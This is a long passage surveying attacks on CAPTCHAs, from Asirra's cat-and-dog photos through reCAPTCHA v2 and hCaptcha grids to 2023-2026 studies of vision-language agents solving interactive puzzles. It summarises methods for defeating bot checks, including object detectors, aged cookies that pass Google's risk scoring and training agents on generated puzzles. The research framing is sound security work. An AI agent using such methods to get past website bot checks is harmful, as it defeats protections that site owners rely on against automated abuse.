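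Combining this with a second test, in which visitors label rising and falling sounds, cut the programs' best pass rate to 3 percent, while 76 percent of people passed. People took a median of 82 seconds to complete both tests. The group tried only general-purpose models, not a program built to measure each sound and apply the known limits of human hearing. Although the test is meant to improve access, the group warned that people whose hearing differs from most people's may give the wrong answer.

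## Asirra, Microsoft's cats-and-dogs test

In 2007 Microsoft Research introduced Asirra (Animal Species Image Recognition for Restricting Access), which displayed 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out the cats. Such photographs seemed a safer basis for a CAPTCHA than letters or speech, because they vary so much in pose, background and lighting. Elson and colleagues reported that people could pass the test 99.6 percent of the time in under 30 seconds. They estimated that a computer would have a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, "barring a major advance in machine vision". Five months after they published, Philippe Golle had a program that passed one time in ten using fairly ordinary methods.

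### Three million labelled pets

The idea for Asirra came from Hotcaptcha, a website that asked visitors to pick the attractive people from a set of photographs. Opinions about who is attractive differ between people and cultures. Asirra's designers told The Spokesman-Review, when they first showed the test in March 2007, that they wanted a question with a definite answer. Websites could use Asirra for free, and it was less annoying than retyping distorted letters. According to the designers' description, reproduced on a Hugging Face page for the photographs, one tester's four-year-old kept asking to play "the cat and dog game" again.

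The photographs came from Petfinder, a pet adoption website. Volunteers at thousands of shelters in the United States and Canada had already labelled more than three million of them and were adding nearly 10,000 a day. In return, Asirra put an "adopt me" link under each picture.

Asirra kept the labels secret, which violated the 2003 rule that a CAPTCHA may hide only its random choices. Microsoft's *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit*, a patent on one of Asirra's safeguards, divides CAPTCHAs into two classes. In the first, the only secret is a random number, which a public program turns into a puzzle. The second, which includes Asirra, also depends on a secret database. Asirra's designers relied on the database's size to protect it.

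The size of Asirra's photo database protected it less than it might seem. Each challenge contained 12 photographs, so paid workers could have labelled three million of them in as few as 250,000 challenges. At the $4 per 1,000 answers that DeCaptcher charged for Asirra in early 2010, this would have cost $1,000. Repeated photographs and wrong answers would have multiplied the cost several times, but it would still have been small for anyone who needed a lot of accounts.

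The secrecy made independent testing harder. According to Yu and Yan, in *Security Design in Human Computation Games*, Golle had to have 13,000 photographs labelled by hand. Yu and Yan thought this so tedious that they designed an online game to do the labelling. In the game, two pairs of players compete for a passing animal's gold coins by agreeing on whether it is a cat or a dog.

### Where 1 in 54,000 comes from

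Random guessing passes once in 4,096 tries. The designers consulted computer-vision experts, who thought it would be difficult for a program to exceed 60 percent accuracy per photograph without a major advance. At 60 percent, the chance of getting all 12 right is 0.6¹², or 1 in 459 (0.2 percent). Golle later compared his own result with this estimate for machine vision.

The published figure of 1 in 54,000 is more than a hundred times lower. It seems to account for two safeguards, partial credit and the token bucket, which have opposite effects on it.

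Partial credit helps people who make a single mistake. A visitor who gets 11 of the 12 photographs right doesn't pass, but moves to an intermediate state. If the next answer has at most one mistake, the visitor passes, and otherwise starts again. Let α be the chance of getting all 12 right, β the chance of getting exactly 11 right, and γ = α + β. Microsoft's model then implies that the average number of challenges before a visitor passes is

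**(1 + β) / (α + βγ)**

A program that guesses needs an average of 3,957 tries to pass instead of 4,096, so it gains almost nothing. Accepting any answer with 11 right would have let it pass once in 315 tries. For a program with 60 percent accuracy, the average falls from 459 to 404.

The token bucket makes things harder for visitors who fail a lot. A second Microsoft patent, *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*, describes giving each network address or session a supply of tokens that attempts use up. Once the bucket is empty, Asirra treats a correct answer as wrong but puts a few tokens back, and the visitor must give a second correct answer before those run out. If a program succeeds with a small probability p and the refill is r tokens, its success rate falls to about

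**r × p²**

With p = 1/404 and a refill of three, this is 3/404², or 1 in 54,000. The refill of three is an assumption, but the designers probably used it, because the result is so close to the published figure.

The 99.6 percent pass rate for people also seems to depend on partial credit and a second challenge. Microsoft's patent reports that partial credit cut the share of people rejected after two challenges from 2.8 percent to 0.4 percent, which matches the 0.4 percent left over when 99.6 percent pass. If 2.8 percent of people fail twice in a row without partial credit, and their failures are independent, about 17 percent fail any one challenge. People would then pass a single challenge about 83 percent of the time, which corresponds to 98.5 percent accuracy per photograph. That is still a good result, but 83 percent is the fairer number to compare with a program's success rate on one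 try.

### Colours and textures

Golle's program used the colours and textures in each photograph and did not try to find an animal. It divided the photograph into a grid and recorded which colours appeared in each cell. It also compared the photograph with thousands of texture patches, each five pixels square, which might show a bit of fur, grass or carpet. For each patch, it recorded how closely the best-matching part of the photograph resembled it.

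Golle fed these measurements to support vector machines, the kind of classifier that worked best in Tam's audio attack, training them on 8,000 labelled photographs and testing them on 2,000. The colour and texture classifiers combined were right on 82.7 percent of photographs, so Golle put the chance of solving a whole challenge at 10.3 percent, about fifty times the designers' estimate of 0.2 percent.

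Most of that factor comes from having to get all 12 photographs right. Golle's program was less than 1.4 times as accurate per photograph as the experts had expected. Another version of the abstract, from Golle's conference listing, describes a single classifier that was 80.6 percent accurate, which would pass 7.5 percent of challenges. Two more percentage points per photograph therefore raised the success rate by more than a third.

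It is unclear how much the program learned about cats and dogs themselves. Colour and texture describe the whole photograph, so the program may have picked up differences in where people photograph the two animals as well as differences in their fur. This didn't matter to an attacker, since the test photographs came from the same source. But it makes the attack a poor example of the win-win argument, because vision researchers would have learned little about recognising animals from a program that relied on such differences.

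Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez (2009), in *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs*, attacked Asirra without image recognition. They studied the photographs Microsoft had made public and found that properties of the image files helped to separate cats from dogs. They called the designers' stated security margin "quite optimistic". The same approach worked on HumanAuth, another test based on labelled pictures, and they found no easy way to secure either scheme.

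### The safeguards against a better program

Elson's group had calculated how much its safeguards would help against a program with 60 percent accuracy. The same calculation gives very different results for Golle's program. The table shows the average number of tries per success, assuming a refill of three tokens and a bucket that is already empty.

| Accuracy per photograph | No safeguard | Partial credit | Token bucket | Both |
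|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 4,096 | 3,957 | 5.6 million | 5.2 million |
| 60% (experts' limit) | 459 | 404 | 70,000 | 54,000 |
| 82.7% (Golle) | 10 | 6.5 | 45 | 23 |

Partial credit works only if most near misses come from people. Against a program that guesses, a near miss is good evidence of a person, because guessing gets exactly 11 of the 12 photographs right only about 0.3 percent of the time. Golle's program would get exactly 11 right about 26 percent of the time if its errors were independent, compared with about 15 percent for people. Partial credit would have raised the program's success rate from 10 to 15.5 percent. Golle concluded that partial credit weakened Asirra considerably and advised against offering it.

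Golle was more positive about the token bucket, which he thought could keep "an appealing balance between usability and security". On the figures in the table, it would have cut his program's success rate to about 2.2 percent. A person who passes 83 percent of the time would need between two and three challenges on average to get past an empty bucket, which is irritating but bearable. In his March 2008 preprint, Golle wrote that his attack didn't rule out deploying Asirra securely, provided websites chose suitable safeguards.

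This view was reasonable in 2008, but only for some websites. A success rate of 2.2 percent is below the 5 percent threshold but above the 1 percent one, and more than 200 times Microsoft's limit for text CAPTCHAs. The token bucket also has no effect until it is empty, so an attacker with a botnet could make a few attempts from each machine and move on, passing about a tenth of the time at first.

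The bucket's other weakness is that its protection depends on the square of a program's success rate. It cuts the success rate of a program that passes one time in 459 by a factor of about 150, but cuts that of Golle's program by a factor of only four to five. A program that nearly always passes would need about two tries instead of one. The safeguard therefore lost most of its value when programs became good enough for websites to need it.

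Microsoft put Asirra on Club Bing more than a year after Golle presented his paper. Attackers there could use DeCaptcher, a service with paid human solvers, instead of his program. The workers succeeded 47 percent of the time, well below the 83 percent implied by Microsoft's own tests, perhaps because they hurried.

### Recognising faces

Asirra was still protecting a number of websites in 2012, when Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues at Oxford and Hyderabad quadrupled Golle's success rate. Their paper, *Cats and Dogs*, was mainly about telling 37 breeds of cat and dog apart. They reasoned that a pet's body bends too much for a program to model its shape well, while its face stays much the same. They described a face as one large template joined by imaginary springs to eight smaller ones, each holding a pattern of edges. The program moves the small templates around, looking for the best match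 with the picture, and lowers a match's score the more the springs stretch.

One classifier looked for the best cat face and the best dog face in each photograph, and a support vector machine used their two scores to choose between cat and dog. It was right on 92.9 percent of 24,990 Asirra photographs, which gives a 42 percent chance of passing a challenge.

The group's tests on its own photographs suggest why it did so much better than Golle. A classifier that used only texture from the whole picture got 82.6 percent right, almost the same as his. The two face scores alone got 94.2 percent, and adding texture raised this only to 95.4, so most of the improvement over texture came from finding the animal's face. This was progress on a problem that vision researchers cared about, which Golle's attack was not, so it fits the win-win argument better.

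The group also trained its program without any Asirra images, using its own collection of 7,349 pet photographs from Flickr, Google Images and two social networks for pet owners. An attacker therefore didn't need Asirra's secret database, because pictures of cats and dogs were widely available. Keeping the database secret would have protected a test based on a more obscure distinction for longer, but visitors might not have known the answers.

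### The Kaggle contest

In autumn 2013 Kaggle, a company that runs data-analysis contests, used Asirra's photographs for a contest called Dogs vs. Cats. Kaggle opened its challenge by mentioning the computers that had beaten people at chess and *Jeopardy!*, then asked, "Can you tell Fido from Mittens in 2013?" (quoted in Lopez, 2013). Contestants received 25,000 labelled photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and had to classify other, unlabelled ones.

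According to Machine Learning Mastery's *Develop a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Step-by-Step to Classify Photographs*, the contest listed Golle's accuracy, rounded to 80 percent, as the best so far. Parkhi's group had already reached 92.9 percent the year before, so accuracy improved less during the contest than it seemed to, though still by a lot.

Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9 percent accuracy, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). He used OverFeat, a program for deep neural networks that he had written during his PhD. Such a network learns which features of a picture matter, without being told to look for faces or fur. Sermanet had recently used similar methods to win part of ImageNet, a much broader image-recognition contest. The second-placed entry apparently used a ready-made feature extractor from Berkeley, so by then a contestant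 could do very well with existing tools.

| | Accuracy per photograph | Chance of passing a 12-photograph challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' limit, 2007 | 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle, 2008 | 82.7% | 10.3% |
| Parkhi and colleagues, 2012 | 92.9% | 42% |
| Sermanet, 2014 | 98.9% | 88% |
| People in Microsoft's tests (implied) | 98.5% | 83% |

The last two rows are so close that their order could be due to chance. The human figures are inferred from rejection rates, and Kaggle measured accuracy on single photographs, so the 88 percent assumes that errors on different photographs are independent. But Asirra depended on people doing clearly better than programs, and they no longer did. Repeating the test couldn't restore that advantage, and the token bucket would have inconvenienced people at least as much as the program.

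The attack also soon became routine. A later Microsoft blog post, *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition*, describes a rented machine processing all 25,000 photographs in under 23 minutes, or about two-thirds of a second for every 12. Training a simple classifier on the results took another 36 seconds. The classifier correctly labeled 98.89 percent of the photographs held back for testing. That score would have earned second place, although Kaggle used a different test set, according to the post.

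### The end of the service

Asirra outlasted the contest by at least several months. In September 2014, a contributor to *web-security technologies, CAPTCHA, v1* (2014), a W3C mailing-list discussion about accessibility, still linked to its page. They called it "an older project" and said it did not work for people who use screen readers. Microsoft has since closed the service, but the exact date and the company's reasons are hard to establish. The contest result would have been reason enough, and the lack of a version for blind visitors had always limited where websites could use it.

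Microsoft offers a subset of the Asirra photographs for download, and telling the cats from the dogs has become a common first exercise for people learning to train neural networks.

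## Image grids in reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha

Asirra gave every visitor the same kind of test. Google's reCAPTCHA v2, released in late 2014, is designed to spare most visitors a test. The visitor clicks a box marked "I'm not a robot", and Google uses the visitor's cookies, browser and past behaviour to decide whether the click is enough. This is called risk scoring. Only visitors Google considers suspicious get a puzzle, usually a grid of photographs. Programs could solve most of the grids by 2016, but it is harder to say when the service as a whole was broken, because a program also has to pass the risk scoring.

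### The checkbox and the grids

In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis worked out what happens after the click. The browser sends back Google's tracking cookie, which lets Google recognise previous users of its services even if they are signed out. It also sends the results of several checks, one of which makes the browser draw a hidden picture. Different browsers draw it slightly differently, so Google can check whether the result matches the browser the visitor claims to be using.

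At first, Google still showed some visitors distorted text, and it gave the hardest text to those who had solved many puzzles or failed the browser checks. Programs could already read this text, so Sivakorn and colleagues suspected that Google was using it against hired typists.

In the original grid, the visitor saw a sample photograph, usually with a word such as "wine", and picked the similar ones from nine candidates. Google later settled on two tasks. In one, the visitor sees nine separate photographs and selects those that contain, say, a fire hydrant. Sometimes a new photograph replaces each one selected, and the visitor continues until no hydrants are left. In the other, Google cuts a single photograph into 16 squares, and the visitor marks every square that contains part of a motorcycle.

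The two kinds of grid differ in the same way as neatly spaced and crowded letters in text CAPTCHAs. A program only has to identify what each photograph shows when the photographs are separate, but when a single photograph is divided into squares, it also has to find where a motorcycle begins and ends, including any square that contains only a bit of tyre.

hCaptcha, from the company Intuition Machines, used a grid of separate photographs and was meant as a drop-in replacement for reCAPTCHA. It used visitors' answers to label pictures for other companies and paid website owners a share. It became a serious rival on 8 April 2020, when Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, announced that it was switching to hCaptcha because of reCAPTCHA's cost and privacy problems.

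### Naming what the pictures show

Sivakorn's group sent each photograph to an online service that returned tags, such as "red wine", "glass" and "merlot". Their program picked the photographs whose tags matched the word in the instructions or came close to it in meaning. The program also searched the web for other copies of each photograph and, since Google often reused pictures, compared each one with 3,000 photographs that the group had labelled by hand. It solved 70.78 percent of 2,235 live challenges, taking an average of 19.2 seconds per challenge.

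Google's lenient marking helped the program a lot. About three-quarters of the puzzles had two right answers, and Google accepted a selection of both plus one wrong photograph, so the program always picked three. On 700 stored puzzles, the best tagging service found the exact answer to 40.2 percent but would have passed 61.2 percent under Google's rules. Three photographs picked at random from nine include both right ones 7 times in 84, so random guessing would have passed about 6 percent of all puzzles. That is above the 5 percent threshold credited to reCAPTCHA's developers.

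The group also built a version that used no online services. It solved 41.57 percent of the stored puzzles in 20.9 seconds each, on ordinary hardware. DeCaptcher's paid workers solved 46 percent of the same puzzles in 22.5 seconds each, for $2 per 1,000, though they may not yet have been used to this kind of puzzle. The online version solved 83.5 percent of 200 challenges from a similar CAPTCHA at Facebook. Facebook's puzzles were easier for it because the photographs were larger and the wrong answers were unrelated to the right ones, whereas a Google grid might show only food.

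After Sivakorn's group reported the attack, Google removed the sample photograph, stopped forgiving mistakes and changed the risk scoring.

In 2019 Zarras, Gerostathopoulos and Méndez Fernández, in *Can Today's Machine Learning Pass Image-Based Turing Tests?*, tested six commercial tagging services on 10,500 stored reCAPTCHA challenges. For each service and each subject, they used labelled examples to find which tags best predicted a right answer. The best services solved about 40 percent of the challenges exactly, and 79 percent with one mistake allowed. Using the best service for each subject raised the second figure to about 87 percent. If Google mostly required exact answers by then, 40 percent is the better guide to how often the services would have passed.

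Zarras and colleagues thought the attack would be profitable at one or two cents per puzzle. But that is $10 to $20 per 1,000 puzzles, several times what human solvers charged.

### Finding objects in street scenes

Google then replaced its simple pictures with crowded street scenes, and for a while this worked. In *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021) report experiments, run until March 2020, in which four image-tagging services, tested 100 times each, solved only 19 to 47 percent of live challenges. A service would often list the car and the traffic light in a square but not the crosswalk it needed to find. A classifier the group trained on 98,000 pictures solved only 21 percent.

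They did much better with an object detector. Their program marked every square that overlapped a box to which the detector had given the right label. They trained one detector on a public collection of everyday photographs, and another on about 6,900 pictures they had labelled for subjects the collection lacked, such as crosswalks and chimneys.

The program solved 656 of 788 live challenges, or 83.25 percent, in 19.93 seconds on average. On puzzles whose pictures did not change, it solved 85 percent in 17.5 seconds, and the 2023 comparison of people and programs used only this result. When new photographs replaced the selected ones, the program solved 71 percent of 87 challenges and took 43.5 seconds.

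Google had also begun to blur some pictures or add noise to them. In 52 badly distorted photographs, the detectors found 114 of 203 objects. Hossen and colleagues retrained the detectors on photographs they had distorted in similar ways, plus 500 distorted ones from Google, and the detectors then found 167. As with distorted text, the attacker only had to retrain.

hCaptcha's grid was much easier. Hossen and Hei solved 259 of 270 live challenges, or 95.93 percent, in 18.76 seconds each. They used a small network on a machine limited to 2 GB of memory and no graphics card. They had not even needed to label hCaptcha's pictures, because all nine of its subjects were in a public collection, from which they took 45,000 training photographs. Tagging services needed no training at all and solved 92 to 98 percent.

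The network was about 88 percent accurate on its own test photographs. If its errors were independent, it would get nine pictures in a row right 32 percent of the time, or 70 percent with one mistake allowed. hCaptcha often allowed a mistake, but its pictures must also have been easier than the test photographs. Some errors were also harmless, since mistaking a boat for a train doesn't matter if the puzzle asks for bicycles.

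All these attacks relied on tools and photographs that other people had made for general purposes. The attacks followed progress in computer vision and did little to cause it, so they don't offer much support for the win-win argument.

### How real visitors do

The best data on human users comes from a live website. For *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) put reCAPTCHA v2 on the pages where University of California, Irvine students created computing accounts or recovered passwords, and kept it there for 13 months in 2022 and 2023. The 3,625 people they could identify didn't know they were in a study. Google's dashboard recorded 9,538 sessions, each covering one visitor's whole attempt to pass the CAPTCHA.

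In 7,629 of those sessions, or 80 percent, the click alone was enough. The other visitors got images and passed 93 percent of the puzzles, and only 19 sessions ended in failure. The click took 1.85 seconds on average, and a session with images took 10.3. These times are estimates based on the assumption that the fastest 80 percent of sessions had no puzzle, but they do fall into two clear groups. By the same method of estimation, first-year students had to solve images in about 38 percent of their sessions and final-year students in about 13 percent. Perhaps the older students' browsers had built up more history that Google trusted.

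Paid workers had passed reCAPTCHA's images 81 percent of the time, slightly less often than Hossen's program. But the Irvine students were faster and more accurate than the program, so people may still have been about ten percentage points more accurate in 2020. The students were young, though, and the researchers had chosen Google's easiest setting.

Searles and colleagues conclude that reCAPTCHA v2 has an immense cost and "no security", and that websites should drop it. They estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on all versions of reCAPTCHA, assuming 100 million sessions a day. They gathered most of their evidence on cost and annoyance themselves, but they based their conclusion about security on other people's attacks. Everyone in their study was a real person, so it couldn't measure how many programs reCAPTCHA v2 blocked.

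### What "100 percent" counts

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported solving 100 percent of reCAPTCHA v2's tests, compared with 68 to 71 percent in earlier work. They used two versions of a newer detector. They trained one further on about 14,000 labelled pictures to classify separate photographs, and used the other without further training to outline objects in a single photograph. The second version could recognize only nine of Google's 13 categories, so the program skipped puzzles about the other four.

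The 100 percent is the share of sessions the program passed, not the share of challenges it solved. Google serves another puzzle after a wrong answer, and sometimes after a correct one, and the program kept going until it got the tick. In one series of 100 sessions it always succeeded, but it needed 19 challenges on average and once needed 91. Its classifier's first-choice label was right for 82.4 percent of single pictures, so it did not solve every grid.

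Sivakorn's 70.78 percent was a success rate per challenge. At that rate, a program that had five tries and needed only one correct answer would pass 99.8 percent of the time. The comparison with 68 to 71 percent is therefore a poor measure of progress. The comparison also omits Hossen's 83.25 percent, although Plesner and colleagues cite that paper.

Their results are more informative about the risk scoring. They ran the same solver on Google's demonstration page under several conditions, most with 50 to 100 sessions, and counted the challenges in each session. The last column is one divided by the mean number of challenges per session, which roughly estimates the chance that any one challenge ended the session with a tick.

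| Conditions | Mean challenges | Median | Chance per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network address, no cursor movement | 19.1 | 9 | 5% |
| Changing addresses, no cursor movement | 19.2 | 13 | 5% |
| Changing addresses, cursor moves in straight lines | 9.7 | 7 | 10% |
| Changing addresses, cursor moves in curves | 8.4 | 5 | 12% |
| As above, with a real user's cookies and history | 2.7 | 2 | 37% |
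| A person, with changing addresses, cookies and history | 3.5 | 2 | 29% |

In the first row, the program passed about 20 sessions and then got stuck. The group gave up after nearly 200 challenges in a single session. The 100 percent therefore applies only to a program that keeps changing its IP address.

The solver was no better at recognising motorcycles in the fifth row than in the second, but its chance of passing per challenge was seven times as high. Most of that difference must come from how much Google trusted the visitor. The person's result supports this. Students at Irvine passed 93 percent of their image puzzles, so it is hard to believe that this person could solve only 29 percent. Google evidently required several correct answers before it gave the tick, and the person always had to solve at least two.

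This is why the person and the program needed similar numbers of challenges. They shared a network service, an automated browser and a browsing history, so Google had much the same reasons to doubt both. The comparison also had only one person, who mostly got the puzzles with replaced photographs, while the program mostly got the other kinds. The difference in means was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but such a small study doesn't establish that people and programs do equally well.

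### Scoring or grid

Suppose the scoring lets a visitor through on the click alone with probability r, and a visitor who gets puzzles eventually passes with probability g. The chance of getting in is then

**r + (1 − r) × g**

Of the Irvine students, 80 percent passed the checkbox without being shown an image grid, and 99 percent of the rest solved the grid, so 99.8 percent got through overall. An attacker can try to raise either rate. A program that nearly always passes at the checkbox doesn't need to recognize images.

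In 2016, Sivakorn's group found that a Google cookie could pass the checkbox without an image challenge from its ninth day, even if nobody had browsed the web with it. Signing in to a new Google account lengthened the wait to 60 days. The group could create more than 63,000 cookies a day on one machine, and used them to pass 52,000 to 59,000 checkboxes a day from a single IP address. At $2 per 1,000, these passes would have sold for over $100 a day. Google changed the scoring after the group reported the problem. The method did not involve AI, so no definition of a CAPTCHA based on hard AI problems could have ruled it out.

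The scoring seems to have become stricter afterwards. In 2016 it made no difference whether the cursor moved naturally or whether the browser signalled that a program was controlling it. By 2020 Hossen's group had found that their solver's success rate fell to 32 percent when they used a common tool for automating browsers. Google blocked 12 of 100 requests and rejected many answers that looked correct. The solver worked normally with a less common tool on the same machine and from the same address. By 2024, according to Plesner's figures, moving the cursor roughly halved the number of challenges.

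*Robot Visions* reports the most recent figures, from 2026, for a program with no trusted history. The program used two free models on a laptop, neither trained on CAPTCHA pictures. The models gave the exact answer to 58 percent of stored puzzles with separate photographs and 43.5 percent of those with a single photograph. In 500 live sessions, each with a fresh browser and at most 20 challenges, the program passed 92.6 percent of the time. Successful sessions took a median of three challenges and 57 seconds.

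If one correct answer were enough and the tries were independent, a solver with 43.5 percent accuracy would fail 20 times in a row about once in 90,000 sessions. The program failed in 37 of 500 sessions. *Robot Visions* attributes this to the scoring, which kept some visitors under suspicion whatever they answered. The type of puzzle also mattered. The program succeeded in 99.5 percent of sessions with only separate photographs, and in 86 to 88 percent of those in which at least half the puzzles used a single photograph. Both explanations could be right if Google gives the harder puzzles to visitors it trusts less.

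reCAPTCHA's grid, as a test of whether a visitor can recognise objects, was broken by 2016 under every success-rate threshold researchers have proposed, from 0.01 to 50 percent. Google's move to street scenes temporarily brought the success rate of the cheapest attacks back below 50 percent, but not below 5 percent. hCaptcha's grid was broken by 2021 at the latest, and probably from the start, given how well ready-made services could solve it.

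In the published tests, the scoring rarely kept out a program that took some care to look like an ordinary visitor, but it did slow programs down and make them change addresses. This made attacks more expensive, so the service could still be worth having on a site where accounts are worth little, even though the puzzle no longer distinguished people from programs.

Outside researchers may also have missed some of the filtering. When Hossen and Hei reported their attack, hCaptcha replied that it would have been fairly sure their traffic was automated, that they would never have noticed its further countermeasures, and that website owners earn nothing for traffic it has flagged. But the researchers had registered 369 fake accounts in 400 attempts on their own test site, and their dashboard showed a small payment for the puzzles their program had solved. This is evidence against hCaptcha's explanation,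 at least for that traffic.

Google made changes after the 2016 report. Hossen's group told Google about their attack in August 2019, but by March 2020 they had seen no change that would stop it. Google learned of the *Robot Visions* results on 6 September 2026. Google's lawyers also turned down the Irvine group's request for large-scale data on reCAPTCHA v2. The data might have helped show how many programs the scoring stops.

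## Interactive puzzles and vision-language agents, 2023 to 2026

Once programs could name the objects in a photograph, some CAPTCHA companies turned to puzzles in which the visitor has to do something with the picture. On GeeTest's slider, the visitor drags a piece into a gap. In other puzzles, the visitor turns a picture to a matching angle, clicks icons in a set order, finds the shape that differs from the rest, or swaps two tiles to make a winning line on a board.

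Specialised programs could already do some of this. In the 2023 comparison by Searles and colleagues, one passed GeeTest's slider 96 percent of the time. But a slider program can't solve a board puzzle, so an operator with many kinds of puzzle could keep switching between them. That defence fails if one program can solve them all. The most likely candidates are vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, and agents built on them, which can also click, drag and type.

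### Seeing, deciding and acting

In a grid of separate photographs, a click anywhere inside the right square will do. When the puzzle asks for icons in order, a program has to find the icons, work out the order from the instruction, and then land every click close enough to its target. If it gets the icons and their order right with probability q, and each of k clicks lands close enough with probability c, its success rate is

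**q × cᵏ**

A program that always works out the correct clicks but lands only 80 percent of them will pass a four-icon puzzle 41 percent of the time. Errors compound across clicks as they did across letters in distorted-text CAPTCHAs.

*CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules for Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 research collection of 20 puzzle types. By default, a slider must stop within 10 pixels of the right place, and a dot at the end of a winding path must land within 15. Other puzzles require reasoning before the visitor acts. The visitor must work out what the other shapes have in common to find the odd one out, and must plan the swap in the board puzzle before making it.

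### General-purpose models on unfamiliar puzzles

The first results on Open CaptchaWorld were poor. In the scores that Sun and colleagues reproduce, a browser agent passed 40 percent of the puzzles when it ran on OpenAI's o3 model, 20 percent on DeepSeek-V3 and 5.7 percent on GPT-4o. Nearly all the scores in their list are multiples of 5, as they would be if each agent had tried one puzzle of each type. If so, o3 solved 8 of 20 puzzles, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent.

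In December 2025 Wang and colleagues, who proposed the 40 percent threshold, published a larger test, COGNITION. They gave seven model configurations 378 puzzles of 18 types from the same collection, each as a still picture with its instruction. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only had to state the answer. They averaged 42.3 percent with the original instructions. GPT-5 did best, at 59.4 percent, and more detailed instructions raised its score only to 60.7 percent.

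The models averaged over 60 percent on tracing paths and picking out animals. They stayed below 20 percent on six other types of puzzle: adding up dice, placing a dot, choosing the largest area, clicking in order, matching a rotation, and selecting the patches that contain an object.

GPT-5's written reasoning was often sound until it had to give a number or a position. In one dice puzzle, it added its six subtotals correctly and got 92, but it had misread the dice, and the correct total was 69. In another puzzle, it described following a green path to its end and then gave a point more than 700 pixels away. It could also name icons in the right order but still miss them by 40 to 300 pixels.

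Giving GPT-5 two worked examples raised its success rate from 0 to 50 percent on rotation and from 10 to 25 percent on ordered clicks, but lowered it from 30 percent to 0 on patch selection. In the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, GPT-5 described the picture from the worked example, a street festival at night, instead of the one it was supposed to search.

Sun and colleagues tried to catch such errors with CaptchaAgent, a program that has the model draw the puzzle as a text diagram with an exact count of the objects. The model then checks an enlarged crop around the planned click. The program repeats the process on altered copies of the puzzle, such as one with the colours exchanged, and takes a vote. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the success rate on Open CaptchaWorld from 25 to 46.8 percent. Without the diagram, the rate was 29.2 percent. The result dates from October 2026,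 but the group used older models to match earlier tests, so it is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

Newer agents did much better in a June 2026 test. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) had eight agents operate web pages with ten types of puzzle. The table lists the three strongest agents.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page, 10 types | 90.0% | 70.0% | 73.8% |
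| Cluttered page, 10 types | 79.2% | 70.4% | 65.8% |
| Harder versions of 5 types | 62% | 37% | 24% |
| Right answer plus acceptable actions, 8 types | 23.8% | 26.3% | 45.0% |

These averages combine puzzle types with very different success rates. On cluttered pages, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle of five types, including sliders and jigsaws, but only 22 percent of those with icons to click in order and 26 percent of the board puzzles. A website that served only ordered icons would therefore stop the model much more often than the average of 70.4 percent suggests.

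For the last row, Song and colleagues rejected a correct answer unless the record of clicks and drags matched the intended way of solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the scrambled-tile puzzle 96.5 percent of the time on clean pages and never under this rule. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so the drop is a poor guide to how many agents a commercial service would detect from their behaviour.

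### What practice changes

Wang and colleagues thought the errors in COGNITION came from deep limits in how models connect words to positions, and recommended puzzles that combine precise pointing with counting. They made one by adapting a puzzle that asked solvers to select the squares containing a certain animal. In the new version, solvers had to click every visible eye, to within 15 pixels. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95 percent to 0, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3 percent of the time, enough to break the scheme at a 1 or 5 percent threshold. The group argued that people find pointing at eyes natural, but gave no human pass rate.

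The limits also look less fundamental once a model has been trained on such puzzles. For *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (March 2026), Chen, Zhai and colleagues built a generator that produces seven types of puzzle with their correct answers. A larger model received each answer and wrote out reasoning that led to it. The group trained smaller models on about 150,000 of these worked solutions, plus 10,000 examples of recovering from a failed attempt and 73,000 of ordinary computer use. They reported that this training raised one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, from 39.3 to 84.2 percent on 1,000 new puzzles, and from 14 to 100 percent on sliders. GPT-5.4, without this training, passed 56.8 percent of the full set.

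The new puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, which helped the trained model. Chen and colleagues also tested it on 26 types of puzzle collected from commercial services. Averaging their results by type gives success rates of about 43 percent for the trained model and 31 percent for the original, a gain of 11 points, compared with 45 on the generated puzzles. Training helped most where the real puzzles resembled the generated ones. Success rose from 16 to 80 percent on GeeTest's slider and from 36 to 74 percent on reCAPTCHA v2, but only from 62 to 63 percent on hCaptcha. Neither model passed more than 1 percent of GeeTest's five-in-a-row board puzzles.

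These figures are a better guide than the averages to whether a scheme is broken, because an attacker can choose a solver to suit the target. The group's main comparison on the commercial puzzles covered five solvers: two sizes of model, each with and without training, and Halligan, the agent described in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*. On each of the 26 types, at least one solver passed 18 percent of the time or more, so all 26 are broken at the 5 percent threshold. Eighteen are also broken at the 40 percent threshold. Guessing probably accounts for some of this success, since several types are multiple choice. The 26 types include seven kinds of FunCaptcha, which CapSolver's software had returned as "unsolvable" in 2023. The best rates on those seven ranged from 35 to 100 percent.

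(hCaptcha claimed in February 2026 that its challenges "evolve in lockstep" with AI, according to UNU, the United Nations University. A collection of saved puzzles can't test that claim, because the company may have replaced them since.)

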